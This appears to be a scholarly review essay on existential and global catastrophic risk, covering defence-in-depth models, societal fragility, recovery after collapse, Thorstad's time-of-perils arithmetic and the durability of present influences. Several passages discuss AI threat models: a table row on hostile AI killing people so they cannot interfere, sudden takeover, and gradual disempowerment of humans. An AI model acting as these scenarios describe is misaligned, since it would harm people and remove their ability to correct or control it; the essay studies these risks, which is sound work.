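Most wars and epidemics leave survivors, whose fate depends heavily on the society they live in. Some researchers think the character of that society also largely determines how the long-run future turns out. They expect shocks to keep coming, and care more about whether people can contain a shock, survive it and rebuild than about which shock comes first.

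*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes a "global system", the worldwide network of trade, politics and culture on which most people rely. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that this system mediates almost all the risk of a global catastrophe, defined roughly as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Early research often treated asteroid risk as if it depended only on the asteroid, and neglected how well people would cope with the impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues allow a few exceptions, such as an exotic physical event that would destroy everything however well people had prepared.

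### Three defences against extinction

Things go wrong all the time, often in new ways, but hardly any of them could kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain this by three layers of defence:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. People usually discourage activities that harm them, so a dangerous process has to get around this tendency or need very little human help.
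- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Once people recognise that something is doing great harm, they may cooperate to limit it.
- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. People live all over the planet, some have several years' food in store, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers. The probability that it does so in a given period is

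$$p = c \times g \times e$$

where $c$ is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, $g$ is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and $e$ is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The table uses invented numbers.

| | $c$ | $g$ | $e$ | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Better prevention | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
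| Better response | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Better resilience | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| All three defences weaker | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total. Subtracting 2 percentage points from $c$ lowers the total to 0.09%, while subtracting 2 points from $e$ instead lowers it to 0.06%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, $g$ is close to 100% and hard to reduce because the damage is global from the start, so money would do more good spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food.

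For most dangers they recommend spending on all three layers, because the easiest improvements in any layer run out. Suppose the first grant to a layer halves its probability, the second cuts what is left by a quarter, and the third cuts what is left by an eighth. Three grants for prevention would reduce the 0.1% to about 0.033%, while one grant for each layer would reduce it to 0.0125%. A funder with only one grant should choose the best layer.

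Halving one term halves the total only if the other two stay the same, and they might not. Suppose half the catastrophes in the example are easy to contain and never become global, while the other half become global 20% of the time. If better prevention stopped only the easy ones, $c$ would fall from 20% to 10%, but $g$ would rise from 10% to 20%, and extinction would be just as likely as before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled interactions between the layers. They mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

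A catastrophe and a global catastrophe are both mediators in the strict sense, because they are steps in the causal chain that can lead to extinction. A store of food is a moderator, because it affects how often a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If the catastrophe destroys the store, that loss is also a mediator.

Some conditions weaken all the defences at once. In the last row of the table, each probability has only doubled, but extinction is eight times as likely. This is the best argument for worrying about the state of society as well as particular dangers. A regional or great-power war could weaken all the defences by making countries less willing to cooperate. One disaster can also disable the protection against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport that had received diverted traffic after a terrorist attack on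 another airport. The extra traffic meant that planes could no longer taxi by separate routes.

### Why the same disaster can need different remedies

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers by how they get past each defence. The table puts their five examples in plain words.

| Danger | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Terrorists release a virus | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
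| Asteroid | Nobody causes it | The impact affects the whole planet | Dust stops crops from growing |
| Nuclear war by mistake | A warning system gives a false alarm | A few people can launch huge arsenals | A nuclear winter stops crops from growing |
| Nuclear war on purpose | A conventional war escalates | A few people can launch huge arsenals | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
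| Hostile AI | Developers don't foresee how fast it will learn | Its abilities increase suddenly | It kills people so that they can't interfere |

A more reliable warning system could prevent an accidental nuclear war but not a deliberate one. Stored food would help people through a nuclear winter, but survivors who could already feed themselves would need tools and technical knowledge.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, also uses three headings, but these help to show what different dangers have in common. They cover which critical system fails (such as the food supply), how the failure spreads around the world, and why people didn't prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have unrelated causes, but all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way to produce food without much sunlight would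 help against all of them.

Suppose ten possible worlds end in famine after the sky darkens, seven because of nuclear war, two because of an eruption and one because of an asteroid. An emergency food plan that works half the time saves five of these worlds, while preventing every eruption and asteroid strike saves only three. But Avin and colleagues warn that a measure doesn't deserve priority just because it helps against several dangers, since its cost and its chance of working matter too.

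Their third heading covers human failures. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, which an engineer studying only earthquakes and reactors would have missed.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study ordinary disasters have long separated the event from the weaknesses it exploits. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the same idea to existential risk:

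$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

People are at risk only when a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure are all present. The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as buildings too weak to withstand it. Exposure is the contact between the two, which in this example exists because the buildings stand in an earthquake zone.

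The formula is less exact than it looks, because vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units. Multiplying them by hazard is mainly a way of saying that all three must be present. The terms in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' equation are probabilities, so multiplying those has a clear meaning. Splitting risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure is still useful because it draws attention to what people can change. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but builders can make houses stronger and planners can put them elsewhere. *What could go wrong?*, a newsletter post, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations' disaster agency that uses the same split to look for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes.

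Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities mainly by how far people are responsible for them:

- Some come with being human, such as our constant need for food, water and air.
- Some exist because people haven't acted. For example, nobody has deployed a full defence against asteroids.
- Some are side effects of what people have done, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere or putting chips with the same security flaw in computers all over the world.
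- Some are deliberate. A country that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a greater danger of accidental war in order to deter its enemies.

The theorist Kenneth Boulding argued that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if there were no chance they would go off. If he is right, a government can't remove that risk without giving up the deterrence it wants, so better engineering alone won't solve the problem.

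Liu and colleagues use "boring apocalypse" to mean a slow collapse in which several unspectacular problems make each other worse. Historians of collapse have found that a small shock can bring down an already weak society. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical remedy could give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. For instance, a government might pay for more vaccine factories but do nothing about the distrust that would keep people from accepting the vaccine. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) similarly want existential risk research to use more diverse definitions and methods.

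### Whether complexity makes collapse inevitable

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that a civilisation could collapse without ever inventing what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Accumulating many useful technologies that depend on each other could make it fragile enough to collapse. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

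Manheim begins with a system that needs every one of its parts. If there are $N$ parts and part $i$ fails independently with probability $F_i$, the probability that the whole system fails is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - F_i)$$

Suppose a system fails if any of its parts fails, and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The system's chance of failing that year is about 3% with three parts, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500.

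A traditional family farm needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and if an ox died, the family could borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm can depend on satellites, specialised chips, internet connections and distant servers. If the servers stop working, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left or be able to order more. Every other farmer who uses the same service will have the same problem that day, so there may be no neighbour to borrow from.

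The number of parts in a system matters less than whether people build in spares and whether the spares share a weakness. If each of the 100 parts has an independent spare that is just as reliable, a part and its spare fail together only once in 10,000 years, and the system's yearly chance of failure drops from 63% to 1%. But if all the parts and spares run on one electricity supply, which itself has a 1% chance of failing each year, the system's chance of failure rises to 2%.

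Manheim accepts that good design can make complex systems reliable, and gives computer networks as an example. The difficulty is that engineers prepare for the faults they expect, and a company that wants to save money will keep as few spares as it can. The hypothesis needs three assumptions, and Manheim says it would be false if any of them failed:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology continues to favour efficiency over resilience.
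- Economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that robust systems become easy to afford.
- Fragility stays hard to detect, so that some failures take people by surprise.

These assumptions bear on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer people will pay more for safety. People can't pay to remove a weakness they don't know about, but they can pay for general protection, such as food reserves and spare power stations. Trade can also make a society less fragile, because a country that loses its harvest can buy food from one that hasn't. Manheim makes a plausible case that some systems are becoming more fragile, but not that complete collapse is nearly certain.

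According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, Homer-Dixon and colleagues identified three trends that could make a worldwide crisis more likely: human activity is growing in scale, its parts are becoming more closely connected, and it is becoming less diverse. They describe pressure that builds for a long time before a sudden release, several strains that come at once, and a failure that spreads from one system to the next. Researchers have used these patterns to explain the collapse of societies around the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age. But finding such patterns after a collapse is easier than predicting which strained society will fall.

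### Would survivors rebuild?

Some people would probably survive even a terrible disaster, and they could eventually rebuild. European civilisation survived the Black Death, and a disaster that killed 99.9999% of humanity would still leave about 8,000 people. People invented farming separately in several parts of the world, so a new start wouldn't depend on one lucky discovery. Survivors would also have books, scrap metal and domesticated crops, which the first farmers did not.

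A population that survives the initial shock can still die out. Eight thousand people in scattered groups might be unable to find each other or grow food, and could lose skills that depend on many specialists. Industry might be much harder to restart, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. A society that did recover might also have worse values than ours, or collapse again. If it had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from seven in a row would be less than half.

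There is very little evidence on how likely recovery would be. Past collapses were regional, so people outside the region kept their farms, tools and knowledge, and could trade with the survivors or move in. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outsiders to do this. The Black Death left buildings and fields intact, which a nuclear war might not. Even the famous cases are uncertain. Avin and colleagues use Easter Island to show how cutting down too many palms can ruin a society's food supply, but archaeologists disagree about whether the island's society collapsed before Europeans arrived.

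Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent loss of civilisation "an open and important question". The answer could change what people should work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this century has a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone directly and a 2% chance of a worldwide collapse with survivors. If survivors fail to recover in one case out of 100, permanent collapse adds 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, a fifth as much as direct extinction. If they fail in one case out of four, it adds 0.5 points, five times as much as direct extinction. Work on resilience is very valuable in the second case, while in the first people should concentrate on dangers that could kill everyone directly.

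Researchers disagree about how much shelters would help. Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Nick Beckstead argued that new ones would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. His argument is strongest for a pandemic, which might never reach those groups, and weaker for a disaster that stops farming for years, because submarine crews eventually have to come ashore for food.

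### Decline without a single shock

AI could weaken a society's defences without directly causing a disaster. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made an early version of this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), without assuming that anyone would build AI as capable as people. For example, governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less on other dangers or spend less on safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe possible causal routes but don't measure how much risk they add. They also accept that AI could help people deal with existential risks, and don't try to work out the net effect.

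The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust build up and interact until society is so weak that a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

Suppose, for example, that a society can withstand any shock smaller than one that comes once in 1,000 years on average. Its chance of collapsing within a century is about 10%. If it weakens so much that a once-in-100-years shock would bring it down, the chance rises to 63%, even though shocks are no more frequent or severe. Historians might then blame the collapse on a shock that the society would have survived before it weakened.

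Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, a process that requires no shock. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to treat people reasonably well, and gives people a way to resist. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI tries to seize power. Forethought describes a sudden version of the same problem, in which a dictator no longer needs soldiers or officials.

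People could still use their votes and property to change course, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those powers to weaken too, because economic, political and cultural changes reinforce one another. For instance, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Competition would also put any company or country that held back at a disadvantage.

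In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three things that humanity could lose: its survival, the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, and meaningful influence over its own future. People could permanently lose that influence while remaining alive and even prosperous. But they stress that handing decisions to machines isn't enough to cause this, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each step from handing over decisions to permanently losing control needs its own evidence.

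The hardest claim to establish is that a gradual loss of human influence would be permanent. A slow process gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, so in that respect it should be less dangerous than a sudden one. This advantage disappears if each step makes the next correction harder, as when people lose the skills they would need to take a job back from a machine. People can also respond only if somebody recognises that great harm is under way, and when influence is lost gradually, there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong.

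Resilience might even make the long-run future worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that the feedbacks that keep a system stable can also trap it in a bad state. A society in which people had lost control could be very good at withstanding attempts to reform it, as well as wars, epidemics and crop failures.

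## Whether risk falls and then stays low

The hopeful views described so far rely on different factors, including defensive technology, institutions, wealth and resilience, but they all require existential risk to fall to a very low level and stay there. A society that has recovered from many disasters can still be destroyed by the next one, and even a wonderful civilisation achieves little of its potential if it lasts only a few centuries.

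If the risk per century is always $r$, the chance of surviving $N$ centuries is $(1-r)^N$.

| Risk per century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | About 1 in $10^{97}$ |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Many researchers put this century's risk near 20%. Ord's estimate is one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would more likely than not be gone within four centuries.

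Even a risk of 0.01% per century would make the longest futures extremely unlikely. Bostrom's figure of $10^{16}$ future lives assumes that people live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad (2023) makes this point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, though he gives the figure as 1.6 in a million.

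Bostrom claims that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which he gets by multiplying $10^{16}$ lives by $10^{-8}$. Thorstad replies that this works only for *cumulative* risk, the chance of catastrophe at any time in the next billion years, whereas people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk could require making every century about 100,000 times safer than this one.

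The reply assumes that later centuries will also be dangerous. Suppose humanity, if it survives this century, has an even chance of lasting the full billion years. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at least 50 million lives in expectation, half of Bostrom's figure. Bostrom's calculation is roughly right if risk is going to fall a long way, but otherwise it overstates the number of lives saved by many orders of magnitude.

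### Why greater danger may not make safety more valuable

A simple model shows how much depends on later risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, every century carries the same risk $r$, and a catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is

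$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through it secures this century's value and everything after it, which comes to $v + v(1-r)/r$, or $v/r$. The gain is therefore

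$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If the risk is the same every century, halving it for one century is worth the same whether it is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries, which is also half a century. A higher risk makes catastrophe more likely, but it also means that a catastrophe would destroy less, because humanity would probably have died out soon afterwards anyway.

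Removing a fixed number of percentage points from this century's risk is worth less to a pessimist. Removing a tenth of a point gains half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year if it is 20%. Eliminating all of this century's risk gains only one century, however high that risk is.

One century of everybody's lives is still worth a great deal, and a 1% cut in the risk would be worth a year of them. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile even if it benefits only people alive today, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical. Pessimism could also strengthen the case for this work in a way the formula leaves out, because the same money might achieve a larger $f$ if the danger is great and few people are working on it.

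### A future that grows

One objection is that later centuries could be worth far more than this one. People who settled other stars could far outnumber us and live longer, better lives.

Thorstad also considers it unrealistic to assume that every century has the same value. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the same argument, tests cases in which a century $n$ centuries away is worth $n$, $n^2$ or $n^3$ times as much as this one. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of this century's value.

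| Growth of value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to $n$ | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| In proportion to $n^2$ | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| In proportion to $n^3$ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but it helps a pessimist much less than an optimist.

These curves rise slowly at first, but a civilisation might instead grow very fast and then level off. Suppose a century's value stays at today's level for ten centuries and then jumps to a billion times as much, though any numbers here would be guesses. Even if risk stayed at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth about 11 million centuries at today's value. If the jump came after 100 centuries instead, the same cut would be worth about an eighth of one such century.

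The critics are right that assuming constant value can greatly understate the stakes, if the growth comes soon enough. Higher stakes are a reason to work on safety, but they don't make a good outcome more likely. At 20% risk per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries to reach the jump in value.

Thorstad doubts that growth will be so fast. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Later centuries could then be worth less than this one. The projection is far from certain because it extends today's family sizes over many generations, but it is also far from certain that the population will grow to fill every place it can reach.

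The speed of settlement matters too. In Christian Tarsney's model, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same sum spent on global health only if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that each settlement needs a thousand years to mature before its people move on to the next star, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

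### One danger among several

People usually work on one danger at a time, but the value of that work depends on the other dangers too. If $b$ is the risk from engineered diseases and $r$ is the total risk, reducing $b$ by a fraction $f$ this century gains $fbv/r$. The gain is smaller when the total risk is higher, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die of something else.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Under one of their three risk estimates, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century and assumed that the spending would lower risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities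 is about $100.

Nearly all of this 2,000-fold increase comes from assuming a shorter future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that survivors have 10,000 centuries ahead of them, compared with an expected five or so in Thorstad's calculation. If the 20% risk per century lasted only two centuries and then fell to 0.01%, the cost would be about $35 to $100, a thousandth of Thorstad's figure. Whether biosecurity is good value for money can therefore depend almost entirely on how large other risks are later.

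The constant risk might also be much lower than 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. Uncertainty about a constant risk makes the expected future longer. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, about three times as long as the average of the two risks would imply.

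### The time of perils

The hope that risk will fall is usually named after "the time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot*. Sagan imagined the same history happening on many planets. Life forms slowly, intelligence emerges, and then science gives the inhabitants enormous power to save lives and to take them. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through the time of perils. Others are less lucky or less prudent, and perish.

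Sagan's statement leaves open how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the survivors are. To see why both matter, suppose that the risk is $r$ for $N$ centuries and $r_l$ ever after. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ now gains

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The first part is what people gain within the dangerous period, and it is always less than $fv$. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of the safe future after it.

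The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% reduction in a 20% risk, again measured in present-day centuries.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but its own table and formula give 16.)

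For the reduction to be worth even 100 centuries, the dangerous period must end within a few centuries and the later risk must be around 0.01% or less. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

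The later risk of 0.01% roughly equals Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers alone. The survivors would have to remove nearly all the danger from their own technology to reach that level, and also protect themselves from natural dangers to go below it.

A short time of perils also means that greater danger makes protection more valuable, as people ordinarily assume. If each of $N$ dangerous centuries carries risk $r$ and the future afterwards is very safe, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is proportional to $r(1-r)^{N-1}$, which is highest when $r$ is $1/N$. Raising the estimate of $r$ from 1% to 20% makes the same fractional reduction about 16 times as valuable with two dangerous centuries, but far less valuable with 50. Thorstad's result that pessimism about risk does not make reducing it more valuable therefore holds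 only if the danger lasts a long time.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, by Muñoz Morán, extends these models to allow periods shorter than a century and more ways for risk and value to change.

### Why would risk fall?

Thorstad sees a tension in the pessimists' position. They believe risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

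One reply to people who dismiss the time of perils as wildly improbable from the start is that *Homo sapiens* survived for hundreds of thousands of years in which the risk must have been low. A high risk today would be the exception, and a return to low risk is not obviously stranger than a high risk that never ends. This is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to expect risk to fall as far as required, from 20% to 0.01%. A 2,000-fold reduction would need some mechanism to bring it about.

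Richer societies might pay for more safety, and stronger global governance might enforce the limits Sagan had in mind. People have also put their hopes in space settlement, greater wisdom and AI.

### Settling space

Sagan thought a civilisation has to travel into space to survive. A catastrophe on one planet can't kill people on another unless it reaches them, and giant asteroids are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession.

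Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect people from natural dangers, but points out that these are a tiny part of the total risk on Ord's estimates. A ship could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and an AI that could defeat everyone on Earth would probably threaten the settlements too. Thorstad also notes that other writers, including Daniel Deudney, think space settlement could *increase* existential risk, for instance by contributing to military conflict.

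Suppose there are three settlements, each with a 20% chance of destruction per century. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same century is 0.8%. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from dangers that would destroy all three together, the chance is about 15%.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković has a better argument for settlements around distant stars. If nothing travels faster than light, people there might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad answers that humanity would need many millennia to spread that far. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in nine of lasting even one millennium. Something else would therefore have to lower the risk before distance could help keep it low in the far future.

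### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord both attribute the danger to humanity's power outgrowing its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will develop virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals stay much as they are. Bostrom writes that an optimist could expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks.

Thorstad objects that these hopes lack detail, so he considers what unity could achieve. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so a government that cared equally about everyone on Earth would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of their governments does now. Compared with the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, it would have 20 times as many. He concludes that unity would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to decision-makers, which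 is far less than pessimists need.

This underestimates how much unity could reduce risk, because rivalry itself creates danger. A single decision-maker would have no reason to build the weapon that two rival states build in an arms race, even if it cared no more about safety than they did, so unity could remove that risk entirely.

His argument about patience is stronger. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these have had some effect on climate policy. But great sacrifices for people in the distant future would require a government much more patient than its voters, and they would probably reject such a government.

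Safety can improve a great deal. Airline deaths have fallen fiftyfold, and a second fall of the same size would bring the total to a factor of 2,500. But aircraft makers learned from crashes, and those who argue that growing wisdom will lower existential risk still have to explain how people could improve as quickly without comparable disasters to learn from.

### Protection by AI

Thorstad leaves AI out of both versions of his argument, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious omission because many of the pessimists he addresses expect AI to end the time of perils. They think misaligned AI is the greatest danger, but they also think an AI with the right goals could guard against all the others.

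Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks this hope into 18 premises that it may need. Some concern today's danger, and others concern whether the future would be large and good, or how to value it. Five of them concern whether AI would bring risk down and keep it down:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also prevents misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe.
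- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad aims ever controls it.
- No unforeseen danger defeats it.

Efforts to reduce existential risk could fail. Bernard thinks great-power war might be even harder to prevent than a volcanic eruption, and AI could make such a war more likely by speeding up an arms race. Preventing biological attacks might require more surveillance than people would accept. To make an AI safe, developers might also have to limit its abilities so much that it couldn't protect anyone.

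To show how quickly doubts add up, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each is 50% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. If each is 75% likely, it is 0.56%. He warns against giving these figures much weight, because some premises may not be necessary and the premises are related. For example, an AI that could prevent pandemics and wars could probably also stop a hostile AI.

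The figures are even less useful as estimates of whether *risk* will fall, because several of the 18 premises would mean more risk if true. One is that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. If that premise is false, Bernard's case for the overwhelming importance of safety work is weaker, but humanity is safer. For only the five premises listed above, still treated as independent, the chance that all are true is 3% if each is 50% likely and 24% if each is 75% likely. These aren't forecasts either, but the answer can change by a factor of thousands depending on which premises one counts.

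### How likely does a fall have to be?

Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability, perhaps below 1%. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues that people should average over all the models they find credible instead of relying on their best guess, so a low probability might be enough.

Suppose somebody is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second. The average is 1.7 centuries, 17 times the value under constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a time of perils. If that chance were one in 100,000, it would add less than 2% to the value.

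This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doubting the time of perils is enough to dismiss it. Its weakness is that if the safe future is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it will outweigh everything else. Bernard calls theories with this implication fanatical, and many people think they must be wrong. The reply is also about what to work on, so it doesn't help answer whether humanity will survive.

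### Staying safe

A fall in risk is also worth much less if it doesn't last. Suppose the risk is normally 0.01% per century, but once in every hundred centuries people grow careless and it returns to 20%. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then about 10%, whereas without those ten relapses it would be about 90%.

Thorstad describes this as a problem of cooperation between generations. Each generation bears most of the burden of its own caution, while most of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet. It also can't punish later generations for being careless. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, it would take 100,000 generations with no risk to bring the average down to a target of one in a million per century.

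### What would change people's minds

Surviving the next century without catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the world is safe. A world with a 20% risk of catastrophe over the century has an 80% chance of avoiding one, and a perfectly safe world is certain to, so survival is only 1.25 times as likely in the safe world. Near misses are more informative because there are usually more of them.

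People who expect risk to fall should become less confident if new dangers keep appearing as fast as people control the old ones, if AI helps attackers more than defenders for decades, or if states repeatedly agree to limits and abandon them in the first serious crisis.

Thorstad has asked for a mechanism powerful enough to reduce risk a thousandfold. He would have reason to change his mind if rival states went through several crises without building a decisive weapon, and inspectors confirmed this, or if defences against disease stopped pathogens that the designers of those defences had never seen. For AI, the most persuasive evidence would be systems that people could still correct and that kept finding and removing dangers people had missed, generation after generation.

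Evidence that risk will *stay* low is much harder to get. A world with a 0.01% risk per century is only 2.7 times as likely to survive the next 10,000 years as one with a 1% risk per century. Nobody can wait that long to tell them apart, so confidence in lasting safety would have to come from understanding why the protection works.

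## Whether present influences last

Lower risk, better institutions, kinder values and wider moral concern help the distant future only if they last. If later events undo them within a few centuries, they change almost nothing about a history that could run for millions of years. Two people can therefore agree that a factor is good but disagree about whether to work on it, because one of them expects its effect to fade.

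### The area under the curve

In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023), Ord draws the future as a curve whose height $v(t)$ is how good things are at time $t$. If humanity's history ends at time $\tau$, its total value is the area underneath:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\, dt$$

Preventing extinction lengthens the curve of value over time, while other kinds of work change its shape. The table compares a few of these changes using invented numbers. The example assumes that value rises steadily from 1 unit a year today to 100 units a year in a thousand years, then stays there until history ends in year 1,000,000.

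| Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Add 1 unit a year for a century | +100 |
| Bring all progress forward by ten years; the end date stays the same | +985 |
| Bring all progress forward by ten years; the end also comes ten years sooner | −15 |
| Add 1 unit a year permanently | +1,000,000 |

In the second row, most of the gain from bringing progress forward comes at the far end of the curve rather than in the near future. Humanity skips ten years at roughly today's level and gets ten more at the highest level. If the end also comes ten years sooner, humanity just loses the ten years it skipped. So the value of faster progress depends on what ends history. Faster progress won't make the sun expand sooner, but it might bring forward a disaster caused by technology.

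The permanent gain is what Nick Beckstead calls a trajectory change, and it is so large only because it lasts. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that something would cancel it, it would be worth about 1,000 units instead of a million, roughly the same as a ten-year advance.

### How values could become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for people to preserve a detailed statement of their goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

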